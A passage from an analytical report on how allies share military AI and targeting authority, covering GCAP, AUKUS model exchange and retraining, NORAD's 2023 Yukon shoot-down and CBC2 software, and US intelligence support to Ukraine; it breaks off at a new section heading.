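Without an example, nobody outside the programme can check the complaint. Crosetto also had a reason to press Britain in public that month, because he was asking parliament for more money and needed to show what Italy was getting for it. He was asking because Italy's estimated bill for design and development had risen from €6 billion to €18.6 billion since 2021 (Kington, 2026, *Italy faces GCAP warplane price tag topping $21 billion*).

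The complaint is still plausible. Aviation Week found that industry and government officials accepted that some partners might not want to share sensitive technologies or hard-won industrial skills. The exceptions in Article 5 also give Britain broad legal grounds to withhold them. The complaint may partly reflect different ideas of equal partnership, with Crosetto expecting each country to share what it brought to the project and the treaty committing them to share only what they create in it.

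By July 2026 Crosetto was much warmer in public. After meeting the British and Japanese ministers in London, he praised the countries' common values and their will to build advanced capabilities together, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Gcap*. This was not a retraction, and neither government has announced a settlement of the technology dispute.

### The Franco-German-Spanish alternative

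France, Germany and Spain had meanwhile been working on a rival, the Future Combat Air System. It was to combine a crewed fighter, armed drones and a "combat cloud", a network for exchanging data between them. Marrone writes that, unlike in GCAP, the French procurement agency bought on behalf of all three countries and the main companies formed no joint venture.

Berlin and Paris abandoned the project in June 2026 after months of tension between Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault, according to Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*. Work on the combat cloud has continued, but its future is uncertain. Sprenger (2026) reported in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech* that the project's existing contracts end in 2026 and that German and Spanish companies have asked for more government money to preserve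 the technology. In principle, the network could still connect aircraft that the three countries build or buy separately. The countries would then still have to agree on who may change the shared software that shapes what pilots see.

GCAP's treaty and equal shares probably contributed to its better record, but Edgewing is only a year and a half old and has not yet had to divide up the work of mass production.

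The collapse also left Germany looking for a new fighter, and its interest in GCAP soon tested the partners' unity. In November 2026, Καραϊωσηφίδης (*FT*, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Italy wanted to limit Germany to observer status, with no part in designing the aircraft. The Italian defence ministry called the report completely misleading (Sky TG24, *Progetto Gcap, la Difesa smentisce il FT*, 2026), and Italy told Kington that it fully supported German membership (*Italy backs rapid German membership path into GCAP fighter program*, 2026).

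Any one of the three members could keep Germany out, whatever Italy's real position was. If Germany joined, it would be hard to treat as a lesser member, because under Article 6 every party sends an equal number of representatives to the Steering Committee. Marrone expected newcomers to join as junior partners with little say in decisions, but the existing members would have to create that status through an amendment or one of their further arrangements.

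### Who would order a strike, and who would answer for it

The convention has no article on the use of force. It creates no joint command or common rules of engagement, and it does not require partners to consult each other before sending the aircraft into combat. The Italian government, for example, would decide what Italian jets attack, and the convention gives Britain and Japan no veto.

A partner could still make another's operation harder. If Britain disapproved of an Italian campaign, it could cite national security under Article 5 and hold back technical data for an update, or delay British-made parts. Washington has the same kind of influence over F-35 users, but the GCAP partners would all depend on one another. Britain would need Italian and Japanese parts and engineers for its own fleet, so it would have to expect retaliation.

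Article 54 places international liability for the organisation's activities on the organisation and not on any member, but this probably helps the three governments less than it appears to. The clause might cover a faulty requirement that the agency wrote into a software contract, but it would not obviously cover an Italian air strike, which is an act of the Italian state. The members also fund the organisation, so they could still end up paying for its liabilities.

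The organisation's immunity could also obstruct an investigation into such a strike. Its archives are inviolable under Article 28, so an Italian prosecutor who wanted to know why the agency had accepted a certain error rate in the fusion software could not seize its records unless the agency's chief executive waived the immunity. Article 43 requires the chief executive to do so when the immunity would impede justice, but the chief executive decides whether it would, after consulting the three governments on the Steering Committee.

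## AUKUS: AI models exchanged and retrained among three militaries

GCAP's software is still a plan, but Australia, Britain and the United States have already flown AI models that they developed together. Their partnership, AUKUS, began in 2021. Its Pillar I is meant to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II covers other advanced technology, including AI. Pillar II has produced the closest documented example of jointly built targeting software. Since 2023 the three militaries have trained models to recognise military targets, swapped those models and run them on one another's drones.

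As far as is publicly known, the partners have only simulated strikes. Most of the information comes from their own press offices, which announce successes and leave out error rates.

### The first trial, at Upavon in 2023

In April 2023 more than 70 military staff, civilian officials and contractors took part in the first trial at Upavon, an airfield in southern England. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) organised it. Drones from different countries flew as one swarm and had to detect and track military vehicles in real time. The UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023) names two of the drones, the British Blue Bear Ghost and the Australian CT220. It names no American aircraft, although three American research organisations took part. The vehicles included a Challenger 2 tank, a hired self-propelled gun and a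 troop carrier from the former Eastern Bloc.

Teams from the three countries built and tested the models jointly. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2023), the teams exchanged models, ran them on one another's drones and retrained them during flights. They also added new types of target and immediately shared the results. The US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial* describes the mission as surveillance and reconnaissance, so the Upavon trial did not test how the three countries would approve an attack.

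### Exchange and retraining, step by step

To exchange models, the partners need common formats for input images and output results, so that a model trained in Australia can run on a British drone.

*Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (2019) describes two ways for allies to cooperate on training AI models. In data sharing, they send their images to a partner with enough computing power to train one model for all of them. In model sharing, each ally trains a model on its own images and they exchange only the models, which is useful when the images are too numerous or too sensitive to send. AUKUS has used both methods. An ally that receives only a model can run and test it, but can't see which images were used to train it.

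The clearest account of retraining is Dstl's *UK and US research labs conduct back-to-back AI demonstrations*, which covers British-American trials in late 2022, a few months before Upavon. Together with details from later AUKUS trials, it gives roughly this sequence:

1. **Collecting.** Drones and ground vehicles record images of the area and the objects in it.
2. **Labelling.** People mark what each image contains. A drone pilot from the Irish Guards who worked on the 2026 images called it "a mammoth task", according to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026).
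3. **Retraining.** Engineers feed the labelled images to the existing model on a computer at the ground station, which adjusts the weights until the model recognises the new objects.
4. **Describing.** The team writes a "model card" that sets out the model's strengths and weaknesses, so that users can pick a suitable one and know the risks of using it for something else.
5. **Updating.** The ground station sends the new version to drones that are already in the air.
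6. **Exchanging.** The partners pass the new version to one another, as they did at Upavon.

In the 2022 trial, the models were retrained on the ground while the drones flew. According to the Australian announcement about Upavon, the retraining there took place "at the edge", which could mean aboard a drone or on a computer near the field. The location matters for control because people at a ground station can test a new version before sending it to a drone. A drone that retrained itself could start flagging different things before anyone had checked the new version.

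Dstl's *Developing drone technology for future warfare* describes ANVIL, a target-recognition system that builds on the AUKUS work. ANVIL is part of equipment that three British Army units are now receiving. Soldiers can use the equipment to identify new targets and adapt to changed conditions within 24 hours, far faster than American laboratories used to update F-35 threat files.

### From tracking vehicles to simulated strikes

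The partners added simulated strikes at Project Convergence, a large American-led exercise that Savage and Majumdar, in *AUKUS partners conduct AI-enabled UAV trials*, date to February and March 2024. Several drones from each country shared airspace, and a joint team retrained the models and loaded them onto the aircraft. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) reports that the models detected targets for the simulated strikes.

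GPS World describes one such strike. A British RedKite drone located opposing forces, and a second drone took detailed pictures to confirm the sighting. An "AI officer" in the command post then checked the information and authorised an Australian XT-8 drone to carry out the simulated attack.

The model could also combine work from several countries. Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI, said that the partners could now use "any combinations of datasets, models, algorithms and platforms", according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems*. Sablon also said that they no longer trained models only on American operational data. The broader training data probably makes the models better at recognising things that American forces rarely encounter, but it also makes it harder to tell which country's choices led to a particular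 recommendation.

In October 2024 the partners practised controlling each other's equipment. According to the Australian Department of Defence, operators in the United States controlled uncrewed systems near Jervis Bay in Australia, and operators at Jervis Bay controlled systems off the American coast. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) reports that in July 2025 Australia demonstrated from Jervis Bay that it could hand control of a British uncrewed submarine, then in Britain, back to the British. The Royal Navy (2025) identifies the vessel as the 12-metre Excalibur. It is unclear whether Britain could have taken back control without Australia's cooperation, which it would want to be able to do if the two disagreed about a mission.

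That test was part of the Talisman Sabre exercise, in which the partners also tried to detect, disrupt and delay an amphibious landing at Shoalwater Bay in Australia. Their personnel used autonomous systems in the air, on land and at sea for surveillance and simulated strikes "under the direction of a military headquarters". The Australian list of trials does not name the headquarters or describe how it approved targets.

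In March 2026 soldiers from the three countries took drone swarms to Salisbury Plain for a three-week experiment. They spent the first two weeks preparing and planning, and took turns flying missions in the third. An operator assigned an area to as many as six drones, up from two in earlier exercises. The software divided the area among the drones, which scanned it and sent back images. A lance corporal told the Australian Department of Defence (2026) that it was "a pretty simple AI software". People repeatedly confirmed or corrected what the models had identified, which improved the models' ability to spot targets among trees.

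A shared command hub let the partners exchange mission and sensor data almost instantly. According to the British Army, information from a British swarm went first to a British server, which passed it to the American and Australian servers. In principle, this lets each country withhold data at its own server, although a system built for instant sharing leaves little time to decide.

The three armies also had to agree in advance on what a swarm may and may not do. The British Army compares setting these limits to giving orders to a soldier. The limits may be the closest thing AUKUS has to common rules of engagement for software, but the partners have not published them.

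### The same software in three submarine hunters

AUKUS has gone further with software that searches for submarines. All three countries fly the P-8 patrol aircraft and drop sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. In December 2023, Dstl (2023) reported that British algorithms had processed data on American patrol aircraft for the first time. A few weeks later, Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official and later a co-author of the West Point cadet experiment, said at a Center for Strategic and International Studies event that the partners wanted one algorithm that could use all three countries' sonobuoys and run on all their P-8s, as C4ISRNET reported.

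Jointly developed algorithms flew on an Australian P-8A for the first time at Talisman Sabre in July 2025. They analyse and classify underwater data so that crews can find submarines faster than they could alone. The Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025) adds that the team tested new versions against each other during the exercise. This is good practice because it can reveal when an update has made a model worse, but the department has not released the results.

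A P-8's crew would find it harder to catch a mistake in sonar classification than one in a drone's pictures. An officer can look at a photograph of a lorry and disagree with the software, but the crew can't see a submerged submarine and would have to check the classification mainly against more sonar data.

### When one country's images change another country's targets

An invented example shows how an exchange might go wrong. Britain, Australia and the United States share version 7 of a model that recognises military vehicles. It gives each object a score between 0 and 1, and drones flag anything above 0.70. Australian engineers find that the model misses rocket launchers mounted on lorries, so they add 600 photographs of these launchers, taken in dry, empty terrain, to the training data. They retrain the model overnight and share it as version 8. The next morning, a British drone uses version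 8 over farmland.

| Object below the drone | Score in version 7 | Score in version 8 | What the British officer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launcher on a lorry | 0.48 | 0.91 | A new and correct alert |
| Farm lorry carrying irrigation pipes | 0.22 | 0.74 | A new and false alert |
| Tank under netting | 0.83 | 0.66 | No alert, where version 7 would have given one |

A load of pipes looks much like a row of launch tubes from above, and the model could not learn the difference from the Australian photographs because they included no farm traffic. The retraining also lowered the tank's score as a side effect. The officer can look at the farm lorry and reject the alert, but may never learn about the tank.

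The Australians tested version 8 on rocket launchers and saw a large improvement. The British had tested version 7 over farmland. Both could truthfully report that they had tested the model, but nobody had tested version 8 over the farmland where the British used it. Britain could have caught the problem by running its old farmland images through version 8 before loading it, if it had kept a good set of them and had the right to delay the update.

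The AUKUS partners tested their systems with joint evaluation procedures at Upavon, and the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024) describes "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. But these testers mainly look for ways an enemy could defeat the system, not for side effects of an ally's well-meant update. The announcements do not explain whether each country must approve a new version before its own aircraft run it.

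### The undersea vehicle project

On 30 May 2026 the three defence ministers announced the first "signature project" under Pillar II. The partners will develop payloads (mission equipment) for use across their fleets of uncrewed undersea vehicles. The first payloads are due in 2027. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) lists surveillance, strike, mine countermeasures and the protection of seabed infrastructure among the missions. Britain will contribute £150 million, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS Announces Its First Pillar II Signature Project* (2026).

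The Australian announcement does not mention AI, but Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, describes the payloads as AI-enabled in *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Later news makes his description plausible for some of them. Britain is to lead work on an imaging sonar, an anti-submarine sensor and a device with "non-kinetic" effects, which act on a target without physically striking it. Naval Today's *Three new sensor payloads to help AUKUS UUVs detect underwater threats* (2026) says the three are meant partly to detect and classify threats, a task for which the partners already use AI on their P-8s.

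The plan also includes weapons. On 13 September 2026, Excalibur launched an inert American torpedo off Scotland, according to Rafidiarimanda's *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (2026). The test mainly checked whether the weapon and the vehicle would work together mechanically, electrically and in software. In October, Australia revealed that payloads for its own undersea vehicles could include sea mines, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Government unveils AUKUS Pillar 2 payloads* (2026).

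Human control is harder under water than in the air. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, and sound carries far less information, so a commander may be unable to see a picture of the target before approving an attack. The practical alternatives are to bring the vehicle up to communicate, which could expose it, or to decide before launch what it may attack. If a government chose to decide before launch, the classification software would in effect apply the commander's order hours later, and an ally's update to that software could change which vessels the order covered.

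### Licence-free trade and its exceptions

Since 2024, Australia, Britain and the United States have allowed most defence goods, technology and services to move among them without individual export licences. This presumably includes most military AI models and training data, which would be difficult to exchange frequently if every transfer needed a licence. The American exemption took effect on 1 September 2024, Britain issued a matching general licence, and Australia changed its law.

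Squire Patton Boggs describes two main limits on the exemption. Every party to a transfer must be an authorised user or registered with the American authorities, and more than 700 British and Australian organisations have enrolled. The technology must also not be on a list of excluded items. The State Department found that about 18 per cent of relevant requests in one sample period fell outside the exemption because of this list.

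The list still includes classified payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles, so it could cover the technology the signature project is meant to produce. The ministers promised in May to shorten it, but by 4 June they had not published an amended version.

The change probably matters more for companies and routine use than for trials, since the partners were already exchanging models at Upavon in 2023. It removes a reason for delay but does not require the partners to share. Britain, for example, could still withhold new sonar recordings from Australia even if it could legally send them.

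### Three policies on human involvement

The partners have no single published standard for the human role in an attack. In a 2022 policy on military AI, Britain's defence ministry called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment ...", and requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. In a 2019 paper for a United Nations expert group, Australia instead described a "system of control", a chain of checks running from design and legal review to training and rules of engagement.

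None of these policies requires a person to approve each attack. The American directive covers weapons, so a model that only recommends targets may fall outside it.

AUKUS announcements have not settled what human control the three partners require. In August 2024, Dstl's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* promised "context-appropriate meaningful human control". The Australian announcement of the same trial, published the same day, mentioned only the safe and responsible use of AI. American officials have long avoided the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks, so a British press release is weak evidence that the United States has accepted it.

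The differences would matter more for an undersea vehicle that classified a sound as an enemy submarine after three hours out of contact than for a drone whose operator was watching live pictures. An American commander might consider the instructions given before launch to be enough human judgement, while a British one might want the vehicle to report back before attacking. If both navies used the same payload, its software would have to support both approaches, and somebody would have to choose the default.

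### Proposals for Australia

Mako wants Australia to settle its own position early in the project. He proposes that the Australian Defence Force write a doctrine on meaningful human control that specifies when a person must intervene. An independent review body within the force would check high-risk systems against the doctrine before they entered service. Testing would include poor communications, enemy interference and contacts that are hard to identify.

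He also wants the three countries to agree on when autonomous systems may operate without direct human oversight, and on how to contact one another quickly after an incident. His main concern is accidental escalation. An autonomous vehicle might misread a signal and provoke a response before any human could react, and investigators might struggle to tell whether the cause was an order, an accident or a software fault.

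The proposal for independent review addresses a real weakness. Mako points out that the partners approach software assurance differently and may update AI components faster than anyone can validate them. But a review before entry into service would approve only one version. Soldiers who can adapt a system within 24 hours could soon be using a different one, which also complicates the legal duty to review new weapons. The review body would need the power to examine updates and enough access to British and American models to do so properly. Mako suggests that Australia could get this access by having more of its firms do the software and testing work. Having its engineers run the tests would also give Australia some practical influence over what the partners put into service.

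Other proposals would tie the three militaries more closely together. The United States Studies Centre's *Impact and effort* (2026) recommends exploring links between AUKUS exercises and the Joint Fires Network, an American system that uses AI to combine battlefield data and support targeting. According to the paper, the allies would share a common picture of the battlefield while each kept control of its own response. Each ally would formally make its own decision, but it would be responding to a picture that the American network had largely put together.

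### Approval, refusal and liability

The announcements contain nothing to suggest that any of the three states has given up authority over its own forces, but they also contain very little about how that authority worked in the trials. In their accounts of the 2024 exercise, the British and Australian governments do not mention the "AI officer" who approved the simulated strike. If that officer was American, an American authorised a simulated attack by an Australian drone, and it would be useful to know whether an Australian had to agree first. In a NATO air campaign, a national representative with a red card could have refused the strike.

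Refusing software raises problems that refusing a strike does not. The partners have not explained whether one of them can reject an update and keep using the old version while the others adopt the new one. It is also unclear what happens if a country wants its data back. Britain could stop sending new images, but a model already trained on British images would keep what it had learned unless the partners retrained it without them.

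Each partner has some protection against being cut off. If Australia holds a working copy of a model's weights and the tools to retrain it, the United States cannot easily switch that model off. Australia would then have more independence than most F-35 users have with their threat data, although if cut off it would still lose its partners' new images and improvements.

The announcements do not specify who would be held responsible for a mistaken strike. In the farmland example, the British officer approved the target, Australian engineers supplied the misleading images, and an American laboratory might have written the training software. Investigators would need to know which version the drone was running, whose images were used to train it, and who had tested it and on what. The three governments have not disclosed whether they keep a record of this, or whether each could demand to see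 the others' part of it.

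## NORAD: a two-nation command with shared software

Unlike the AUKUS partners, which share AI models but keep separate commands, Canada and the United States have run a joint command since 1958, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), though the newest command and control software in its operations rooms is American. NORAD watches for aircraft and missiles and doesn't choose targets on the ground, so it is only partly comparable to an AI targeting project. But in February 2023 an American pilot shot down an object over Canada, and both governments had to explain in public who had given the order.

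### One commander, two governments

Under the 2006 treaty, which the Government of Canada's *Agreement on the North American Aerospace Defense Command* reproduces, NORAD's commander answers to Canada through its chief of the defence staff and to the United States through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The deputy must come from the other country and takes over whenever the commander is absent. Both governments must approve both appointments. Canada's Department of National Defence noted when the two countries signed the treaty that, by tradition, the commander is American and the deputy Canadian.

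The treaty gives the commander operational control of the forces each country makes available. The commander can therefore send American fighters into Canada for a mission, and a Canadian deputy in temporary command could do the same. Moving the fighters permanently to a new base requires their own government's approval.

The commander oversees three regions: Alaska, Canada and the continental United States. According to the Department of National Defence's *NORAD Authorities and Operations*, the Canadian region's headquarters is in Winnipeg, while an air defence sector at North Bay, Ontario, directs the aircraft in detail.

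The American general who commands NORAD also heads US Northern Command, over which Canada has no authority. On the same day, the general may therefore act for both governments through NORAD and for the United States alone through Northern Command.

### Who may order a shot

General Wayne Eyre, then Canada's chief of the defence staff, testified in March 2023 that the "engagement authority", the person who can approve a shoot-down, is the prime minister over Canada and the president over the United States, "regardless of whose aircraft are there" (House of Commons Standing Committee on National Defence, *Evidence*, 2023). The treaty does not specify who holds this authority.

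A commander of Canada's air force gave much the same account, recorded on openparliament.ca, but added that the Americans would not decide alone to shoot down an aircraft over Canada unless they saw a threat to the United States. That exception could be broad. A hijacked airliner over southern Ontario might be only minutes from Detroit, and both governments could then reasonably claim the decision.

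The United States has delegated some of these decisions in advance. On 11 September 2001 the order to fire on hijacked airliners came from Vice President Dick Cheney, because no procedure existed. Later that month President Bush authorised certain commanders to give such orders, and the Indiana Daily Student's *Generals now able to down airplanes* (2001) reported that two Air Force generals had received this authority. By 2013 it had moved further down. NORAD's chief of air defence operations told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Noble Eagle Flies On*, 2013) that trained "engagement authorities" sat at regional air defence centres. Pilots could fire only on orders from these officials or in self-defence. NORAD was then launching fighters about 135 times a year over the United States but had not met a real suicide attack since 2001, so nobody had used the delegated power for its main purpose.

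Canadian officials call the decision to use lethal force over their own territory a political one. The treaty would allow advance delegation there too, since it calls for plans, approved by both governments, that are "capable of rapid implementation in an emergency". Canada presumably has some arrangement for when the prime minister can't be reached in time.

### The object over Yukon

The 2023 case allowed hours for consultation. NORAD detected a slow object over Alaska late on Friday 10 February, and two American F-22 fighters followed it, according to the Pentagon's *Statement on Today's Actions by North American Aerospace Defense Command*. The object was not transmitting its position or communicating with air traffic control. Commanders wanted to see it in daylight before deciding anything. Lieutenant-General Alain Pelletier, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, told the House of Commons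 Standing Committee on National Defence on 17 February that it crossed into Canada about five minutes after sunrise (*Evidence*, 2023).

Eyre saw no sign that the object could attack anyone, but it was flying at about 39,000 feet, where it could endanger airliners. Eyre spoke to NORAD's commander and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, while Prime Minister Justin Trudeau spoke to President Biden and the two defence ministers spoke to each other.

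Eyre preferred that Canadian CF-18s fire, but directed that whoever had the "first best shot" should take it. Freezing rain had delayed the CF-18s at their base in Alberta. At 3:41 p.m. Ottawa time, with the Canadian jets roughly five minutes away, an F-22 destroyed the object about 100 miles inside Canada. It used a heat-seeking AIM-9X missile, according to the Pentagon statement that HSToday quoted. The CF-18s carried an older version that Canadian officers believed would also have worked.

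Eyre said that the operation came under the Canadian region and that a Canadian officer, General Huddleston, made the final decision. Huddleston was acting under an order from the Canadian prime minister, and the pilot who fired was American.

The first public accounts differed on who authorised the shot over Yukon. CTV News' *Norad shoots down unidentified object over Yukon, PM Trudeau says* reported Trudeau's statement that he had personally ordered it. The White House's *Readout of President Biden's Call with Prime Minister Trudeau of Canada* (2023) said that both leaders had authorised it and that Biden had authorised the use of American fighters. Canada's defence department later settled on a version in which the prime minister directed the shot and the American president concurred.

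These versions are compatible if Trudeau consented to a shot over Canada and Biden to the use of an American aircraft. On that reading, Biden could have kept the F-22 from firing but not the CF-18s behind it. Biden's consent may not have been legally necessary, since the F-22s were already under NORAD's operational control. If it was necessary, even a permanent joint command needs something like the red card that national representatives hold in NATO air campaigns.

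The governments also disagreed about where the Canadian jets were. The Pentagon said that CF-18s had joined the aircraft following the object before the shot, but Canadian generals testified that the CF-18s were still on their way. Since even close allies with a shared headquarters can give conflicting accounts, an inquiry into a mistaken shot would need the original radar and communications records rather than press releases.

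American forces shot down three other objects that month under different authority.

| Date, 2023 | Location | Command responsible | Canada's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February | Off South Carolina | US Northern Command | Supported the decision |
| 10 February | Off northern Alaska | US Northern Command | Supported the decision |
| 11 February | Central Yukon | NORAD | Prime minister ordered the shot |
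| 12 February | Lake Huron, American side | US Northern Command | Jets took off but did not fire |

NORAD helped to track all four. For the Alaskan object, Canada's defence minister, Anita Anand, joined a call at the Pentagon and conveyed support for shooting it down, according to the Department of National Defence's *Statement from the Minister of National Defence* (2023). The shared radar picture gave Canada early knowledge and a chance to comment, but the United States made the decision.

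### A radar filter and two heads of government

The first of the four objects was a large Chinese surveillance balloon. Radar software normally filters out small, slow contacts because many are birds or other clutter, but NORAD staff loosened the filter after the balloon. Pelletier told the committee that this probably led to the detection of the next three objects, and that it also raised the risk of false contacts.

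So within days, a filter setting had given a president and a prime minister new decisions to make, even though no one had changed the rules on who could order a shot. With the old filter, the Yukon object might have drifted across Canada without Trudeau hearing of it.

The shot was probably unnecessary. Biden later said that the last three objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. A secret *Memorandum for the Prime Minister* (2023), which CTV News published, heavily redacted, in *Read secret memo for Trudeau on unidentified object shot down over Yukon*, called the Yukon object "object 23" and stated that its function and origin remained unverified. It added that most objects NORAD numbers this way turn out to be innocuous. Searchers looked for the wreckage under deep mountain snow. Officials called off the search without identifying the object, so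 the officers who judged it, unlike an Iron Dome crew, never found out whether they were right.

AI could make such settings more important. Eyre told the committee about Pathfinder, a project that combines cloud computing and AI to find threats in large amounts of data. Another Canadian general said staff could already see large and small objects together, but examining them took a lot of work that AI could automate. The software would do more of the sorting that staff now do by eye, and whoever tuned it would decide how unusual a contact must be before an officer sees it.

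### American software at North Bay

The filter change took place inside a joint headquarters with a Canadian deputy commander. NORAD's newer software, Cloud-Based Command and Control (CBC2), comes from the United States alone. Operators at North Bay demonstrated it in January 2024, and by September the US Air Force had delivered it to every NORAD air defence sector, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force deploys cloud-based C2 capability to all NORAD air defense sectors* (2024).

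CBC2 replaces an older system that depended on particular hardware. It can bring more than 750 radar feeds into one display, according to The War Zone's *North American Airspace Defense Getting Cloud-Based Backbone Next Month*. Its AI and machine learning are meant to help staff follow what is happening in the air. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the American eastern sector as saying that the platform also uses the data to "develop courses of action" for leaders. The Watch describes these as real-time suggestions for military action, so CBC2 is an AI decision-support system as well as a display.

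For example, an unidentified aircraft might approach Hudson Bay from the north. CBC2 could combine several weak radar tracks into one and then suggest which fighters and tankers to send. A Canadian officer could still choose others, but if the software had wrongly merged two aircraft into one track, every option on the screen would be based on that mistake.

CBC2 is American software shared with Canada, not a joint product. *Canadian Air Defence Sector introduces new cloud-based command-and-control system* (2024), a notice from Canada's Department of National Defence, places CBC2 within the battle network of the US Department of the Air Force, which made it an official programme in 2022. Canada has set aside C$4.13 billion over 20 years to upgrade command, control and communications for NORAD. That money may pay for connecting or adapting such systems, but paying to connect to CBC2 would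 not make Canada its owner.

Canadian staff at North Bay use CBC2 every day, but using it does not in itself entitle Canada to read its source code, retrain its models or refuse an update. Those rights would have to come from the terms on which the United States shares the software. The NORAD treaty does not grant these rights, because it requires the two countries to share information and intelligence but has no provision on software. A Canadian general could help approve procedures at the joint headquarters and still have to ask the US Air Force why CBC2 ranked one response above another.

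This dependence is less worrying than it would be in a ground-targeting system, for two reasons. First, fighter crews can often inspect an object themselves. In Yukon, pilots did so before anyone gave the order, so the decision didn't rest on a radar track alone. Second, the United States needs Canadian radars to detect what is coming over the Arctic. The Canadian sector at North Bay monitors and controls a northern chain of 10 long-range and 36 short-range sites, so Washington would weaken its own warning if it let the software there fall out of date. A small ally that only received data would not have this protection.

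### Warning of missiles without intercepting them

In missile defence, Canada has agreed to share information but not to take part in the use of force. In August 2004, Canada and the United States amended the NORAD agreement so that its missile warnings could support American interceptors. Six months later, Prime Minister Paul Martin announced that Canada would not take part in the interception. The 2006 treaty kept this division by including warning "in support of United States national commands responsible for missile defense" among NORAD's tasks.

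If a ballistic missile were heading for North America, Canadians on NORAD's staff could help confirm the launch and pass on the warning, work that makes an interception possible. An American command would then decide, under American authority, whether to fire. Martin's refusal kept Canada out of that decision, so Canada could not veto an interception, or insist on one if the missile were falling towards Vancouver and the Americans had few interceptors left.

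NORAD's role also depends on the type of missile. Canada's defence department says NORAD's control mission covers "air-breathing" threats, which include cruise missiles but not ballistic ones. The joint command would therefore handle a cruise missile crossing Yukon, while Washington would handle a ballistic missile passing far above it.

### Golden Dome and the quarrels of 2026

Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, makes that line harder to keep because its designers want it to stop both kinds of missile. In May 2025 Prime Minister Mark Carney confirmed that Canada was discussing it with Washington, and President Trump said joining would cost Canada $61 billion.

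To gain a formal say in the decision to fire, Canada would need to bring ballistic missile interception into NORAD or sign a separate agreement. If it only contributed money or supplied more radar data on the present terms, Americans would still control the interceptors. A missile defense system with only minutes to react would also rely largely on rules that people had approved beforehand, so Canada would have its best chance to influence a particular shot while those rules were being negotiated.

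Canada has been spending more on its side of the system. Fergusson (2026) dates the political support for modernising NORAD to a joint statement by Trump and Trudeau in 2017, although successive commanders had seen the need from as early as 2011. In 2022, Canada announced about C$38 billion for this work over 20 years. The first of its new over-the-horizon radars, which should detect threats much farther away, was due to begin operating in 2028.

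This did not satisfy the Pentagon, which issued a "fact sheet" in November 2026 arguing that Canadian defence spending had limited the country's contribution to protecting North America, according to Global News' *Can’t explain thinking behind Pentagon’s Canada ‘fact sheet,’ McGuinty says* (2026). Euronews' *Pentagon accuses Canada of failing as a credible defence partner* (2026) also linked the criticism to Canada's review of its F-35 purchase. Washington had already suspended a joint defence board that dated from 1940. YAC News' *Hegseth secretly restricts military ties with Canada as tensions deepen* (2026) reported that the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had also signed a classified order restricting military contact with Canada. YAC News is a small outlet, so its report deserves caution. Canada's defence minister, David McGuinty, had said a day earlier that Canada had detected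 no change in military cooperation, according to NetNewsLedger's *Defence minister says Canada has seen no change in U.S. military co-operation* (2026).

Both could be true if an order limited staff talks and visits but left the daily air watch alone. The treaty also makes a sudden break difficult, because a government must give 12 months' written notice before leaving NORAD. That requirement protects the joint command for a year, but it does not oblige the US Air Force to keep updating the software at North Bay in the meantime.

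## Ukraine and the United States: targets passed between allies

Unlike Canada, Ukraine has no defence treaty or joint command with the United States. Since 2022, American officers have located Russian forces and sent the coordinates to Ukrainian commanders, who decided whether to fire. This targeting led to real strikes, unlike the AUKUS trials. For most of the war, the Americans ran the software and shared only its results. Work closer to joint AI development began in 2026.

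The New York Times published the fullest account, an investigation by Adam Entous, on 29 March 2025. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, combines it with other reporting up to the end of Joe Biden's presidency. Jones relies heavily on Entous for what happened inside the headquarters, so the two accounts are not independent on those points.

### How a location reached a Ukrainian gun crew

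In February 2022 the Pentagon sent more than 300 people from the 18th Airborne Corps to Wiesbaden, the US Army's headquarters in Germany. A month later, Ukrainian generals came to meet the American commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue. Over the next few months the Americans and their partners set up a centre there to combine intelligence. American, allied and Ukrainian intelligence staff worked together in a group code-named Task Force Dragon.

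The Americans had satellite images, intercepted communications and reports from aircraft flying along the edge of Ukraine's airspace. According to the New York Times, American and Ukrainian officers met each morning to agree which Russian weapons and units mattered most, and analysts then pinpointed them. In Jones's account, the task force sent Ukraine coordinates and a priority level over a secure system. It did not reveal how it had found the location, because Russia might then have learned of the source. Ukrainian commanders chose whether to attack, and Ukrainian crews fired.

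The Americans and Ukrainians first tried this in May 2022 on a single stationary target. They soon used it to destroy several targets in one battle, and both became faster with practice. Task Force Dragon ended its mission that October. A permanent organisation, the Security Assistance Group-Ukraine, replaced it and grew to 430 military staff from the United States and other allies.

Keeping the sources secret made the locations hard to check. Suppose Wiesbaden sent the coordinates of a Russian headquarters in a village and marked it high priority. If the building was close enough, a Ukrainian officer could send a drone to look at it. If it was 70 kilometres behind the front, the officer might have to rely on the American assessment without knowing whether it came from five satellite pictures or one intercepted call. An officer who receives a score from an ally's AI model but cannot see the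 images behind it is in much the same position.

### What Project Maven contributed

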